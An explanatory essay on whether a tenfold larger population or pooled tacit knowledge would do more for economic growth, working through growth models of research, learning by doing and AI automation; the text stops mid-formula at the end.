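# Shared tacit knowledge and larger numbers of researchers as sources of explosive economic growth

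## The question and the concepts it needs

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means that the world economy grows about ten times faster than it does today. Economists often set the threshold at 30% a year. In most models where AI causes explosive growth, it does so by adding researchers: AI systems do research, research improves technology, and a richer economy builds more AI systems. Another possible route is shared tacit knowledge, which has had much less attention. Workers know a great deal that they have never written down, and each newcomer has to learn most of it afresh, but AI systems might not have to. Dwarkesh Patel's *Questions about the Future of AI* (2025) lists the ability to copy and merge themselves as one of AI systems' advantages over people. One system could therefore in principle draw on what many others had learned on the job.

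On 1 October 2025, on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho asked Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist who works on growth theory and AI, whether economic growth would gain more from a tenfold increase in the human population or from everyone sharing all their tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot. He also asked whether the gain would come once or keep raising the growth rate.

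In Epoch AI's transcript, Trammell expects a larger population to increase output more than shared know-how would. Ten times as many people with the same tastes would make ten times as much, even without any further benefit of size. Shared know-how would have a larger effect only if it made the existing population more than ten times as productive, and Trammell would be "very surprised" by that. Trammell does think that one AI ten times larger would outproduce ten small ones, and doubts only the size of the benefit. Part of the reason is that telecommunications, the internet and academic publishing have made people better at sharing what they know, yet economists have been able to describe growth in broad terms without including that improvement. Trammell also uses the pay for very long working hours as a rough gauge of the benefit, and wonders how many people have any use for everyone else's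 know-how when most jobs draw on separate bodies of it.

The historical part is weaker than the replication part. Later in the same conversation, Trammell said that some past growth must have come from people coordinating better, and in a model with no term for coordination, that growth would be counted as technology. Trammell did not claim certainty and did not address Ho's question about growth rates.

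### Tacit and codified knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills, such as a cyclist's ability to stay upright. The cyclist cannot say how he does it, and may ride perfectly well while holding an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small acts and cues while attending to something else, as a batter attends to the ball and not the bat. If he turns his full attention to the small acts, the performance fails. Recognition works the same way. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned at the bedside to see them in a patient.

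Polanyi argued that teaching a skill succeeds only because the pupil, through intelligent effort, discovers what the teacher could not tell. This was his answer to the objection that people must be able to convey skills, since they teach them. On this view, a longer manual narrows the gap between the instruction and the act but never closes it.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) showed how this gap can affect the spread of a technology by tracing how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members.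 Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it, or exchanged staff with it. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser, and Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

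The electrodes illustrate this best. A source laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both were completely successful. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Such losses can occur without anyone hiding anything, because the people with working lasers did not yet know which features mattered.

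Some scientists did withhold information, however. The university laboratories saw one another as competitors, and scientists told Collins that they would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. Collins also conceded that a new, experimental field probably suited the argument unusually well, and he did not rule out that someone might one day build the laser from papers alone. The study is good evidence that written knowledge can be insufficient, but it doesn't show how much tacit knowledge a whole economy contains.

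*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later and much longer case, in which Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly the ringing of a sapphire crystal dies away. Missing know-how explains only part of the delay, since some Western physicists also distrusted the results and could not rule out that the Russian crystals were special. A Glasgow team succeeded in June 1999, after a visit to Moscow and two weeks of work in Glasgow with a Moscow experimenter. A member of the team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had passed to someone new, who could use it elsewhere.

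Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* (2012), divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational knowledge is tacit only for incidental reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or not realising what another person needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge comes only from living in a society, and Collins's example is a master baker's sense of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still pass. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but sees no present way to spell out the collective kind. Collins later judged that a lot of the laser builders' know-how had been relational. Candour and better manuals would therefore provide some of the benefit of the perfect link between minds in Ho's thought experiment.

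Codified knowledge, unlike tacit knowledge, is recorded in a form that others can use without its author, such as a paper, a blueprint or a program. In *Human Capital and Knowledge*, the economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize for work on growth, describes a round trip between the two. Know-how is stored in the neural connections of one brain, its owner turns some of it into text, and a reader turns the text back into know-how. Both steps take a lot of work. The builders of early expert systems, programs that were supposed to reproduce a specialist's judgement, found the first step much harder than they had imagined, and schools exist to help people with the second. Romer was surprised at how little attention growth economists had paid to this process. Pooling, which means making each worker's existing tacit knowledge available to all workers, would skip both steps.

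### Replication, research, learning by doing and pooling

Ho's two options produce different combinations of four effects, and it is easy to attribute the gains from one effect to another.

Replication is the effect that Trammell relied on. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the standard version of the argument: to double the output of a computer factory, build an identical factory across the street and staff it with equivalent workers. Write A for the stock of ideas, X for everything else that goes into production (people, machines, materials) and F(A, X) for output. Then, for any multiple k,

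F(A, kX) = k F(A, X).

The new factory uses the old design, so A does not have to grow. But X includes machines and materials, and Ho's thought experiment multiplies only the people. In a textbook economy where wages are two-thirds of income (a Cobb–Douglas production function), ten times the workers with the same machines produce about 4.6 times the output. Output reaches ten times its original level once people have built ten times the equipment, and it may never quite get there if land or minerals run short, so Trammell's "ten times" is best read as a long-run benchmark.

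Research adds to A. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at the same time, so a better design raises the productivity of every factory that adopts it. In an example from Romer's (1990) *Endogenous Technological Change*, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. Adding a second factory and another 100 workers doubles the amount of storage produced. If the firm had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours and arrived at a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make three times as much storage as the original one. Doubling every input, including design effort, therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. A larger population benefits in this way if it contains more researchers, though Trammell doubts that progress can speed up without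 limit as more of them work at once.

Learning by doing means that people get better at producing things by producing them, without any need for researchers. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, as Romer summarises it, every increase in the capital stock brings a proportionate increase in knowledge as a side effect. Ten times as many people would gain experience faster once they had the equipment to do ten times the work, so this effect also belongs on the population side of Ho's choice.

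Pooling gives people know-how that others already have, but creates no new knowledge by itself. Romer's comparison of a design with the ability to add suggests how large a change this would be. A design costs almost nothing to copy, while training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Someone who can add can also be in only one place at a time, and their skill is lost when they die. Under perfect pooling, skills would become as cheap to copy as designs and would outlive the people who first had them, though each worker would still have only one pair of hands.

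The phrase "returns to tacit knowledge", which Ho used to introduce the question, therefore has two readings. It can mean the return to accumulating more know-how through more activity, which is learning by doing. A tenfold population has the advantage there. It can also mean the return to spreading existing know-how, which is pooling, and a population that shares everything has the advantage in that. Ho went on to describe pooling. The laser study bears on pooling too, because a working skill existed in one place and laboratories elsewhere lost months because they lacked it. The study provides little evidence about how fast know-how grows with practice.

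If the sharing is permanent, the two readings converge. What one worker learns one day is available to everyone the next, so each person's productivity depends on the experience of the whole workforce, much as it depends on the whole stock of ideas in Romer's theory. One-time sharing would not have this effect.

### Level effects and growth effects

Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, distinguished level effects from growth effects. A level effect raises the path of output but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, while a growth effect raises the long-run growth rate. In an economy that grows at 2% a year, a one-off gain of 50% in output is a level effect, and a permanent rise in growth to 3% is a growth effect.

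| | Start | Year 10 | Year 42 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (2% growth) | 100 | 122 | 230 | 724 |
| One-off gain of 50%, then 2% growth | 150 | 183 | 345 | 1,087 |
| Growth of 3% | 100 | 134 | 346 | 1,922 |

The extra percentage point of growth takes 42 years to catch up with the one-off gain, but is far ahead after a century. Someone who cares mainly about the next two decades might reasonably prefer the level effect.

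A level effect can also look like a growth effect while it is happening. If a tenfold gain arrived evenly over ten years, an economy that would otherwise grow at 2% a year would grow at about 28% a year for that decade, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth, and then drop back to 2%. No one could tell the two effects apart from a few years of growth figures, so how fast a gain arrives matters as well as its size.

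A single tenfold rise in population has a level effect through replication. Pooling existing know-how once also has a level effect, because the stock is finite and people can spread it to everyone only once. With research, learning by doing and permanent sharing, whether the effect is on the level or the growth rate depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to make, and growth models differ on that.

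### Total output and output per head

Trammell's ranking concerns total output. With replication, ten times as many people make ten times the goods, and it is hard to imagine pooling knowledge raising total output by as much. But replication leaves output per head unchanged, whereas pooling raises it by the same factor as total output, because the number of people stays the same.

Suppose that pooling made everyone 50% more productive. Total output and output per head would both rise to 1.5 times their old levels. With the larger population, total output would rise to 10 times its old level, but replication alone would leave output per head unchanged. The larger population can raise output per head more than pooling does only through something else, such as the ideas of its extra researchers, the experience of its extra workers, or the finer specialisation that Trammell expects from size.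 If those gains eventually doubled productivity, the larger population would lead on both measures, with 20 times the old total output and twice the old output per head. Jones explains that this is possible because people do not have to divide the stock of ideas among themselves as they divide machines, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas.

Today, as Patel notes, people can reinvest output in more machines but not in more human labour; once AI lets machines do the work of people, the same investment adds workers. The workforce could then grow tenfold while the number of human beings stayed the same. In that case, replication would raise output per person but not output per worker, counting the machines as workers.

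## Growth models in which more researchers drive progress

If a tenfold larger population only replicates the existing economy, output per person stays the same. Growth theorists have mostly attributed any gain per person to the increasing returns created by nonrival ideas, which any number of people can use at once. A larger population has more people to improve technology and can use each improvement everywhere.

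Increasing returns, however, make it hard for competitive markets to fund research. Suppose that every worker and every machine earns what the last one of its kind adds to output. With constant returns to labour and machines, those payments use up everything the economy makes, leaving nothing for inventors. Romer concluded that ordinary price competition could not support research, and gave inventors some monopoly power in his 1990 model. Technology in that model is partly excludable, meaning that the owner of an idea can charge for some of its uses, for example through a patent, but not for all its benefits. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating firms keep only about 2% of the value they produce. Researchers' earnings are therefore a poor guide to the value of having ten times as many researchers,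 so economists have to model the effect on the whole economy.

### From research effort to growth

In Romer's model, the growth rate depends on the stock of human capital, meaning people's education and skills, and Romer noted that a large population is not enough by itself. But if the population became ten times larger and remained equally skilled, with the same share doing research, research effort would rise tenfold and the growth rate would be permanently ten times higher. Technology that had improved by 1.25% a year would improve by 12.5% a year.

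History does not look like that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how far AI could speed up technological progress, cites an estimate that worldwide research effort grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the pace of progress stayed roughly constant. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a more general idea production function that can accommodate this:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

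Here R is research effort, c is a constant, and A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined. The parallelization exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. At λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The idea-difficulty parameter β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. At β = 2.4, once technology has doubled, the same research effort produces less than a fifth as much growth as before.

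Researchers use up the easy discoveries, which raises β, but they also gain better tools, which lowers it. In Romer's model, the two effects cancel exactly and β is zero. If the effect of better tools were larger, β would be negative, and even a constant number of researchers would produce faster and faster growth. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a case in which the growth rate is proportional to the level of technology. If the first doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year and the one after that a quarter, so the level of technology approaches infinity as year two ends. They infer that β must be positive, since research effort has grown for a long time without growth speeding up.

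With a positive β, technology grows steadily only if research effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. That gives

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) ÷ β.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing at 4% a year, based on US research and productivity data. Technology then grows at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. The ratio λ/β, about 0.31 here, is the degree of increasing returns. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) describes long-run growth as this degree times the growth rate of research effort.

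In this model, lasting growth comes from a growing number of researchers, and a large but constant number would make slower and slower progress. Jones argues that US growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years because of better education, better use of talent and a rising share of resources going to research. Schooling and the research share cannot rise without limit, so the baseline trend of 1.25% could fall over the coming decades, with or without a larger population.

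### Ten times as many researchers

Suppose that the population rises tenfold overnight, that the same share of people do research, and that research effort then goes on growing at 4% a year from its new level. The growth rate of technology immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.75, or 5.6, from 1.25% to about 7% a year. It can't stay there, because every advance makes the next one harder. Solving the equation gives the level of technology after t years, as a multiple of where it would have been without the extra people:

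[10^λ − (10^λ − 1) × e^(−λgt)]^(1/β)

where g is the 4% growth rate of research effort.

| Years after the increase | Growth of technology per year | Technology as a multiple of the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 1.39 |
| 30 | 1.9% | 1.73 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.89 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 2.02 |
| Long run | 1.25% | 2.05 |

This is a level effect that unfolds over decades. Growth is unusually fast for a generation, then returns to its old rate, leaving technology at about twice the level it would have reached on its old trend.

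If the population grows tenfold and technology about doubles, output grows to about 20 times its original level, or twice as much per person, once the stock of equipment has also grown tenfold. Richer people may also invest in more equipment per person. In a textbook economy where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, output per person would then eventually reach nearly three times its original level.

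Fixed inputs such as land reduce this gain. If they account for 10% of output, crowding ten times as many people and machines onto them cuts output per head by about a fifth, and the long-run gain falls from 2.05 times to about 1.6 times. If their share were 31%, the same as λ/β, crowding would cancel the gain from better technology.

The long-run figure depends little on how the difficulty of research is divided between λ and β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also reports an estimate of β = 3.1, which fits the same records if λ is 1. With those values, technology eventually reaches 2.1 times its trend, almost the same as before, because the records mainly determine the ratio of the two parameters. The timing changes more, with growth first jumping to about 13% a year and technology standing 56% above trend after ten years instead of 39%.

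If we ignore land and extra investment, these numbers imply that pooling tacit knowledge would have to make people about 40% more productive within ten years, and eventually about twice as productive, to match the larger population's output per head. In Trammell's comparison of total output, the required gain was more than tenfold.

A tenfold increase in researchers is also much too small to keep technology advancing ten times faster than usual. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that sustaining this pace for a decade would require research effort to jump about 21.5-fold at the start, to make up for duplicated work, and then grow by 40% a year as further progress gets harder. By the end of the decade, research effort would be about 620 times its original level.

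### When output can buy more researchers

If the economy can build AI researchers as it builds machines, their number might grow 620-fold in ten years, which is impossible for a human population. Growth economists call an input accumulable when more output leads to more of that input. Machines have always been accumulable. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that people once were too, and that this explains why growth sped up over most of history.

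According to this argument, when food was scarce, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop made world output grow faster and faster. In the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, people in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. More output then made people richer instead of more numerous, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% per head. AI systems that could do any job more cheaply than a person would restore the loop, because more output would lead to more AI workers, as it once led to more people.

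The historical part is plausible but unproven. In its favour, Davidson cites Michael Kremer's finding that, for five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years, the ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matches the ranking by technology in 1500. But five regions is a very small sample, and Eurasia may have led because it had better crops and animals. Most papers on very long-run growth put more weight on a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution, and estimates of ancient output are too rough to show which account is right.

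In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a theoretical argument that does not depend on the historical record. They write output as Y = A × K^d, where K includes AI workers as well as machines, and d is the combined output share of all inputs that can be accumulated. By the replication argument, d equals 1 if nothing else is scarce, and is lower if production also needs land or anything else that cannot be bought with output.

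To see when growth accelerates, suppose that output is growing at 10% a year and that the economy spends fixed shares of it on research and on new machines and AI workers. Research effort then grows at 10% too, which eventually makes technology grow at about 3.1% a year (0.31 × 10%). If d is 1, the growth of K adds another 10%. Output must therefore grow at 13.1%, more than the 10% that produced it, so the next round of investment is larger still and growth speeds up. If d is 0.6, the two contributions add up to only 9.1%, and growth fades. The general condition for acceleration is

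d + λ/β > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/β to be 0.32, so growth accelerates whenever d exceeds 0.68. They prove that output in the model then reaches infinity in finite time. The model must stop applying before then, but the result shows that nothing inside the model halts the acceleration. The threshold expresses the same condition as the land calculation, which is that growth accelerates if multiplying all the accumulable inputs by ten, and letting technology catch up, would multiply output by more than ten.

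The threshold leaves a wide margin. Davidson's calculations for an automated economy set aside 10% of output for land and natural resources, which puts d at 0.9. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times the energy that people use. Erdil and Besiroglu infer from these figures that there is room for at least a hundredfold expansion, and they put the chance that such physical bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth at between 10% and 33%. But at 30% a year, a hundredfold expansion takes less than 18 years, so even on their figures explosive growth could be brief.

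Partial automation is much less powerful, because each part of the loop weakens when machines do only some of the work in both production and research. In a version of the model that Davidson examines, growth accelerates only if capital's share of output exceeds 75% in both activities, but it is about 40% in recent data. The argument therefore concerns AI that does most of the economy's work, including most research.

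Even when the condition is met, growth can accelerate slowly. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and d = 1 in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the growth rate rises with roughly the 0.22 power of output, so once the economy has settled into that pattern, output has to grow about 23-fold for the growth rate to double. Any sudden jump to 30% growth would have to come mainly from replication, with a workforce that can expand as fast as the economy can pay for it.

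Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that speed separately, in a model with no technological progress. Using 2023 hardware prices and a central estimate of the human brain's computing power, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. The economy would then grow at 30% a year if people saved at least 20% of output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assumed, which is within the range of estimates they cite, people would have to save all of their output. The calculation also leaves out robots. If computers and machines lose about 30% of their value a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%. Cheaper hardware would lower the required rate, as would software that needs less computing power than a brain.

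Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than a third if AI workers could fully replace people. Given near-complete automation, Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth this century about as likely as not, which on their scale means a probability between 33% and 66%.

### Is the result a knife-edge?

Samuel Hammond criticised both analyses in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). His main objection concerns the exponent this section calls d. Once AI removes human labour from the production function, output depends only on technology and accumulable capital. If d is slightly below 1, diminishing returns set in and growth fades. If d is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. A result this sensitive to one number is weak evidence about the real economy, and Hammond called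 the forecasts of explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics".

Steady growth is the knife-edge case in these models. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth is exponential only if d + λ/β equals exactly 1, and it accelerates at any higher value. With λ/β at 0.32, growth accelerates for any d between 0.68 and 1, so the forecast holds even if either number is off by a sizeable amount. Davidson argues that the same is true of growth theory in general. Economists have spent decades looking for models in which growth stays constant, and nearly all of those models need some parameter to take one precise value for no obvious reason. Jones's model avoids this by assuming that the number of researchers grows exponentially, which was roughly true in the twentieth century but may not remain so. Fragility is therefore a stronger objection to a forecast of permanent 2% growth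 than to a forecast of accelerating growth.

This reply answers the charge of fragility but does not show which side of the threshold an automated economy would be on. On that question, Hammond argues that the research return would fall from 0.32 towards zero as the number of researchers grew. As evidence, he points to the falling productivity of research and to Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each extra worker worth very little.

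Neither piece of evidence applies well to the model. β measures the falling productivity of research, so the 0.32 figure already includes it. Qatar's employers add workers to a limited stock of everything else, whereas the model expands machines and workers together. Still, nobody has observed research effort hundreds of times larger than today's, and λ/β could well be lower at that scale. If it fell to zero, growth could no longer accelerate, but it could still be fast. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with $15,000 AI workers produces fast growth with no research return, though it needs d to be very close to 1.

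Hammond's objection about aggregation is harder to answer. A city or a firm can have increasing returns when the whole economy does not, because a city that attracts talented people takes them from somewhere else. In his example, a pizzeria that reinvests its revenue in making pizza more efficiently eventually runs into customers who prefer hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza do not help much with making hamburgers. Some growth models include this effect by having the number of products rise with the population. Ten times as many researchers then spread over ten times as many products, and each product improves no faster than before. The jump to 7% growth would disappear, and any gain in output per head would have to come from the greater variety.

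Davidson found that most models of this kind need two knife-edge conditions to produce steady growth. The best candidate for an exception is a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms keep diluting research at just the rate that holds growth constant. But the model has odd implications: the number of firms has to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson was unconvinced by it but became slightly more inclined to expect steady growth. Hammond quotes Jones's own remark that economists have done remarkably little to measure the increasing returns that come from nonrival ideas, so the value of λ/β is less certain than two decimal places would imply.

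Hammond himself expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before it settles down again, but he doubts that sustained growth would ever reach 30% a year. A temporary speed-up could still exceed that rate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI does some tasks almost without limit, people do the rest, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If people keep 10% of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is one half, output rises a hundredfold, or 58% a year if the growth is spread evenly over ten years. If people keep 25% and the elasticity is one third, output rises eightfold, or 23% a year over the same period. Both results are upper limits because they assume unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, and a transition longer than ten years would lower the annual rates further.

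## Growth models in which know-how drives progress

If much technological progress comes from learning by doing, a larger population still raises productivity, but through everything it produces as well as through its researchers.

### Arrow's model

By the early 1960s economists knew that more machinery per worker could not fully explain the rise in incomes. They attributed the rest to technology that improved steadily over time for no stated reason. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, Arrow (1962) called such trends "a confession of ignorance" and proposed that technology improves through experience. According to *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* (Geanakoplos), Arrow concluded from theories of learning that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Arrow was also struck by a 1936 report by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright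 that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3).

The two ideas do not fit together perfectly, since the Nth airframe is much like the one before it. Arrow measured experience by all the investment an economy has ever made, on the view that each new machine changes the work and gives people something new to learn. If investment is a steady share of output, cumulative investment and cumulative output rise together, and a simpler version of the model uses output:

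A = Q^b

Here A is productivity, Q is everything the economy has ever produced, and b measures how strongly people learn from producing it. Suppose unit cost falls by 20% whenever cumulative output doubles, which is well within the range observed in factories. Then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

### The same equation as for research

Each year, cumulative output rises by that year's output, Y, so Q grows at the rate Y/Q. Productivity grows b times as fast. Since Q equals A^(1/b), that gives

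growth rate of A = b × Y × A^(−1/b).

This is the Jones equation for research, with output in place of research effort, λ equal to 1 and β equal to 1/b. A 20% learning rate makes β about 3.1, which is also the value that fits US research records when λ is 1. But the idea-difficulty parameter has a different meaning here. Progress slows because each further doubling of productivity takes about 8.6 times as much cumulative output, not because researchers have used up the easy discoveries.

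It is hard to tell from past growth alone which model is right. If an economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, research effort grows in proportion to output, and the two equations make the same predictions. Even a trend with no cause behind it would fit, because steady growth in output makes Q^b grow steadily too. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that people have often treated the link between cumulative production and falling cost as causal, and have used this to justify public support for industries.

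The evidence from the distant past is similarly ambiguous. Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, points out that Michael Kremer's model, in which a larger population has more ideas, uses the same equation as a model in which people learn from the hours they work. The two models are equivalent wherever the workforce is a fixed share of the population. Kremer's finding that more populous regions ended up with better technology therefore supports learning by doing as much as it supports invention.

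In Arrow's model, AI systems would speed up progress just by making goods, but in Jones's model they would also have to do research or pay for more of it.

### Ten times as much experience

Suppose that output has long grown at 3% a year, that the population then rises tenfold overnight, and that output rises tenfold with it and goes on growing at 3%. At that growth rate, everything the economy has ever made adds up to about 33 years of current output. The enlarged economy adds ten of those years every year, so it doubles its experience in just over three years. Productivity after t years, as a multiple of its old trend, is

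(10 − 9e^(−gt))^b

where g is 3%. The table sets the result beside the earlier figures for a tenfold increase in researchers.

| Years after the increase | Growth of productivity per year, from learning | Productivity as a multiple of trend, from learning | Productivity as a multiple of trend, from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 1.5% | 1.81 | 1.73 |
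| 50 | 1.2% | 1.95 | 1.89 |
| Long run | 0.97% | 2.10 | 2.05 |

The two columns of multiples are nearly the same, as expected from two versions of one equation. Learning also has a level effect that takes decades to arrive in full, though much of the gain comes in the first ten years.

The early figures are probably too high, because output would rise only about 4.6-fold until people had built more equipment. If they had no extra equipment for the first ten years, productivity at the end of that decade would be 24% above trend instead of 47%.

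The long-run figure, on the other hand, is too low because it leaves out feedback: higher productivity raises output, which adds experience and raises productivity again. *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (Young 1993) shows that with this feedback, productivity grows at bn/(1 − b) if the workforce grows at a rate n. By the same logic, a tenfold workforce eventually raises productivity by a factor of 10^(b/(1−b)), or about 3. If the 3% growth consists of about 2% from a growing workforce and 1% from learning, productivity reaches 1.59 times trend after ten years and 2.2 times trend after thirty. Eventually, total output would be about 30 times what it would have been on its old path, and output per head about three times.

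### Learning when output can buy more workers

Feedback is far more powerful if the economy can turn output into more workers. Write output as

Y = Q^b × K^d

where K is the stock of machines and AI workers, and d is the output share of inputs that people can accumulate. If the economy invests a fixed share of output and little of K wears out, K rises in proportion to Q, and output is proportional to Q^(b+d). Growth then accelerates without limit if

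d + b > 1.

With b at 0.32, the threshold for d is 0.68, nearly the same as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. With learning from experience, though, explosive growth would not require research. AI would need to take over most production, and experience would raise productivity enough to sustain the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek derive an equivalent condition from a model inspired by the economist Robin Hanson, in which experience improves only machines.

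Automation raises growth even before the economy crosses the threshold. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the long-run growth rate climbs without bound as the automated share of tasks approaches the threshold. In the simpler version here, with b fixed at 0.32 and a human workforce that grows at 1% a year, long-run output growth is 1.9% a year if d is one third, 2.8% if d is 0.5 and 5% if d is 0.6. An economy near the threshold would take a very long time to settle at its new rate, so these figures are more an illustration of how growth rises with d than a forecast.

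Beyond the threshold, the acceleration is again gradual. If d is 1, output has to grow about 17-fold for the growth rate to double, compared with 23-fold when research drives progress.

### Counting the same progress twice

Adding the return of 0.31 from research (λ/β) to the return of 0.32 from learning would count learning twice, because economists estimated λ/β by attributing all growth in productivity to research, including any that came from learning on the job. The sum would imply that the economy has increasing returns of 0.63, so a tenfold expansion would raise productivity 4.3-fold instead of about twofold.

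Putting the numbers back into the model reveals the error. Research effort growing at 4% a year would by itself raise productivity by 1.25% a year, which accounts for the entire trend. Output growth of 3% a year would add another 0.97% through learning. The model therefore predicts productivity growth of 2.2% a year, well above the actual 1.25%.

To avoid this, the two returns have to share the observed growth between them:

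(λ/β) × 4% + b × 3% = 1.25%.

If research accounts for all productivity growth, λ/β is 0.31 and b is zero; if learning accounts for all of it, b is 0.42 and λ/β is zero. A b of 0.32 for the whole economy leaves about 0.28% of growth a year for research, which implies a λ/β of 0.07. The two parameters add up to between 0.31 and 0.42 in every case, so a tenfold expansion raises productivity between 2.0-fold and 2.6-fold before feedback, whichever mixture of research and learning is correct. Uncertainty about which model is right therefore matters less for the size of the effect than for what AI would have to automate.

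Groth warns against a similar mistake in adding up the gains from learning. A shipyard's records already reflect some of what it learned from other yards, and different industries often learn the same lessons, so adding every benefit to other firms on top of one factory's measured learning would count some gains twice. Groth's rough ceiling for the economy-wide exponent is two-thirds for the productivity of labour alone. If wages are two-thirds of income, that corresponds to about 0.44 for all inputs together, close to the 0.42 that the growth record allows. The reasoning is casual, as Groth says, but the two limits come from different evidence.

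### Where learning stops

Arrow's equation puts no limit on how much people can learn from experience. Young found this troubling because people have always made things, so steady learning should have produced fairly steady progress throughout history. Yet for millennia Europeans used a harness that choked their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. Chinese technology advanced rapidly until the Sung dynasty ended in the thirteenth century, then barely advanced for six hundred years while the population grew enormously. In Arrow's model, population growth alone should have kept productivity rising.

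Young concluded that workers can learn only a limited amount from each process. They learn quickly when a process is new, slow down as they approach its physical limits, and may stop altogether. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) take a similar view in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*. They attribute long-run productivity growth to invention because improvement in any single process is probably limited, though the one-off gains from experience have been huge in some activities.

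A limit on how much people can learn from making each product could considerably reduce the gain from a tenfold larger population. Ten times the cumulative output is 3.3 doublings, which at a 20% learning rate would raise productivity by a factor of 2.1. If a typical product had only two doublings of useful experience left before something replaced it, productivity would rise by at most 56%, however many more units people made. To get the full factor of 2.1, the larger population would also have to introduce new products sooner.

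In Young's model, research and learning from experience depend on each other. Young ranks all possible goods by sophistication. Research adds more sophisticated goods to the range that people know how to make. Experience gradually reduces the labour needed to make each good until it reaches a minimum, when the good is mature. New goods, such as the early steam engine, start out worse than mature ones. In 1869, a century after Watt's improvements, waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48% of the primary power in US manufacturing. People learn only from making goods that have not yet matured, and Young assumes that what they learn helps every industry equally.

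The size of the market then determines what limits growth. In a small economy, invention is unprofitable, so no new goods arrive and learning eventually stops. In a very large one, invention is so profitable that firms patent goods years before anyone can make them cheaply enough to sell. Growth then depends on how fast workers learn. A research subsidy has no effect on the long-run growth rate, and it slows growth for a while because it draws workers away from the production work they learn from. In economies between these extremes, growth depends on both research and learning.

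Young's formula for the very large economy is

growth rate = ψL / (2 + ψa)

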